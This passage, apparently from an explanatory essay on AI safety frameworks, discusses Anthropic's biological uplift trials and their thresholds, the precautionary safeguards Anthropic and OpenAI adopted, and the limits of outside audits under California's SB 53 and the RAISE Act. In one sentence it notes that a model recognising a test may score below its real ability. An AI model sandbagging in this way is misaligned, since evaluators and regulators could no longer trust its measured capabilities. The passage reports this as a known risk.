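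Results from more realistic trials can be ambiguous near a threshold. Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' plans for biological work and chose a twofold improvement as a warning sign. The improvement was 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5, but evaluators judged the newer Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that these trials were small and had no published margins of error. A model that recognises a test may also score below its actual ability.

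Because of these doubts, both companies applied stronger biological safeguards before they had proof. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold in May 2025 because it could not rule this out, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" that August. Both decisions show a buffer working as intended. The novice trial suggests that the companies may have acted earlier than they needed to, but acting too late could have done much more harm.

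A buffer or a test doesn't help if the company misreads or misreports the result, so Karnofsky also wanted outside auditors and eventually regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law only requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and to disclose how far assessors were involved with each model. The final RAISE Act also leaves out mandatory audits, according to MultiState. METR's stay at Anthropic did not fully substitute for such audits, because the company's redactions keep other outsiders from checking the findings.
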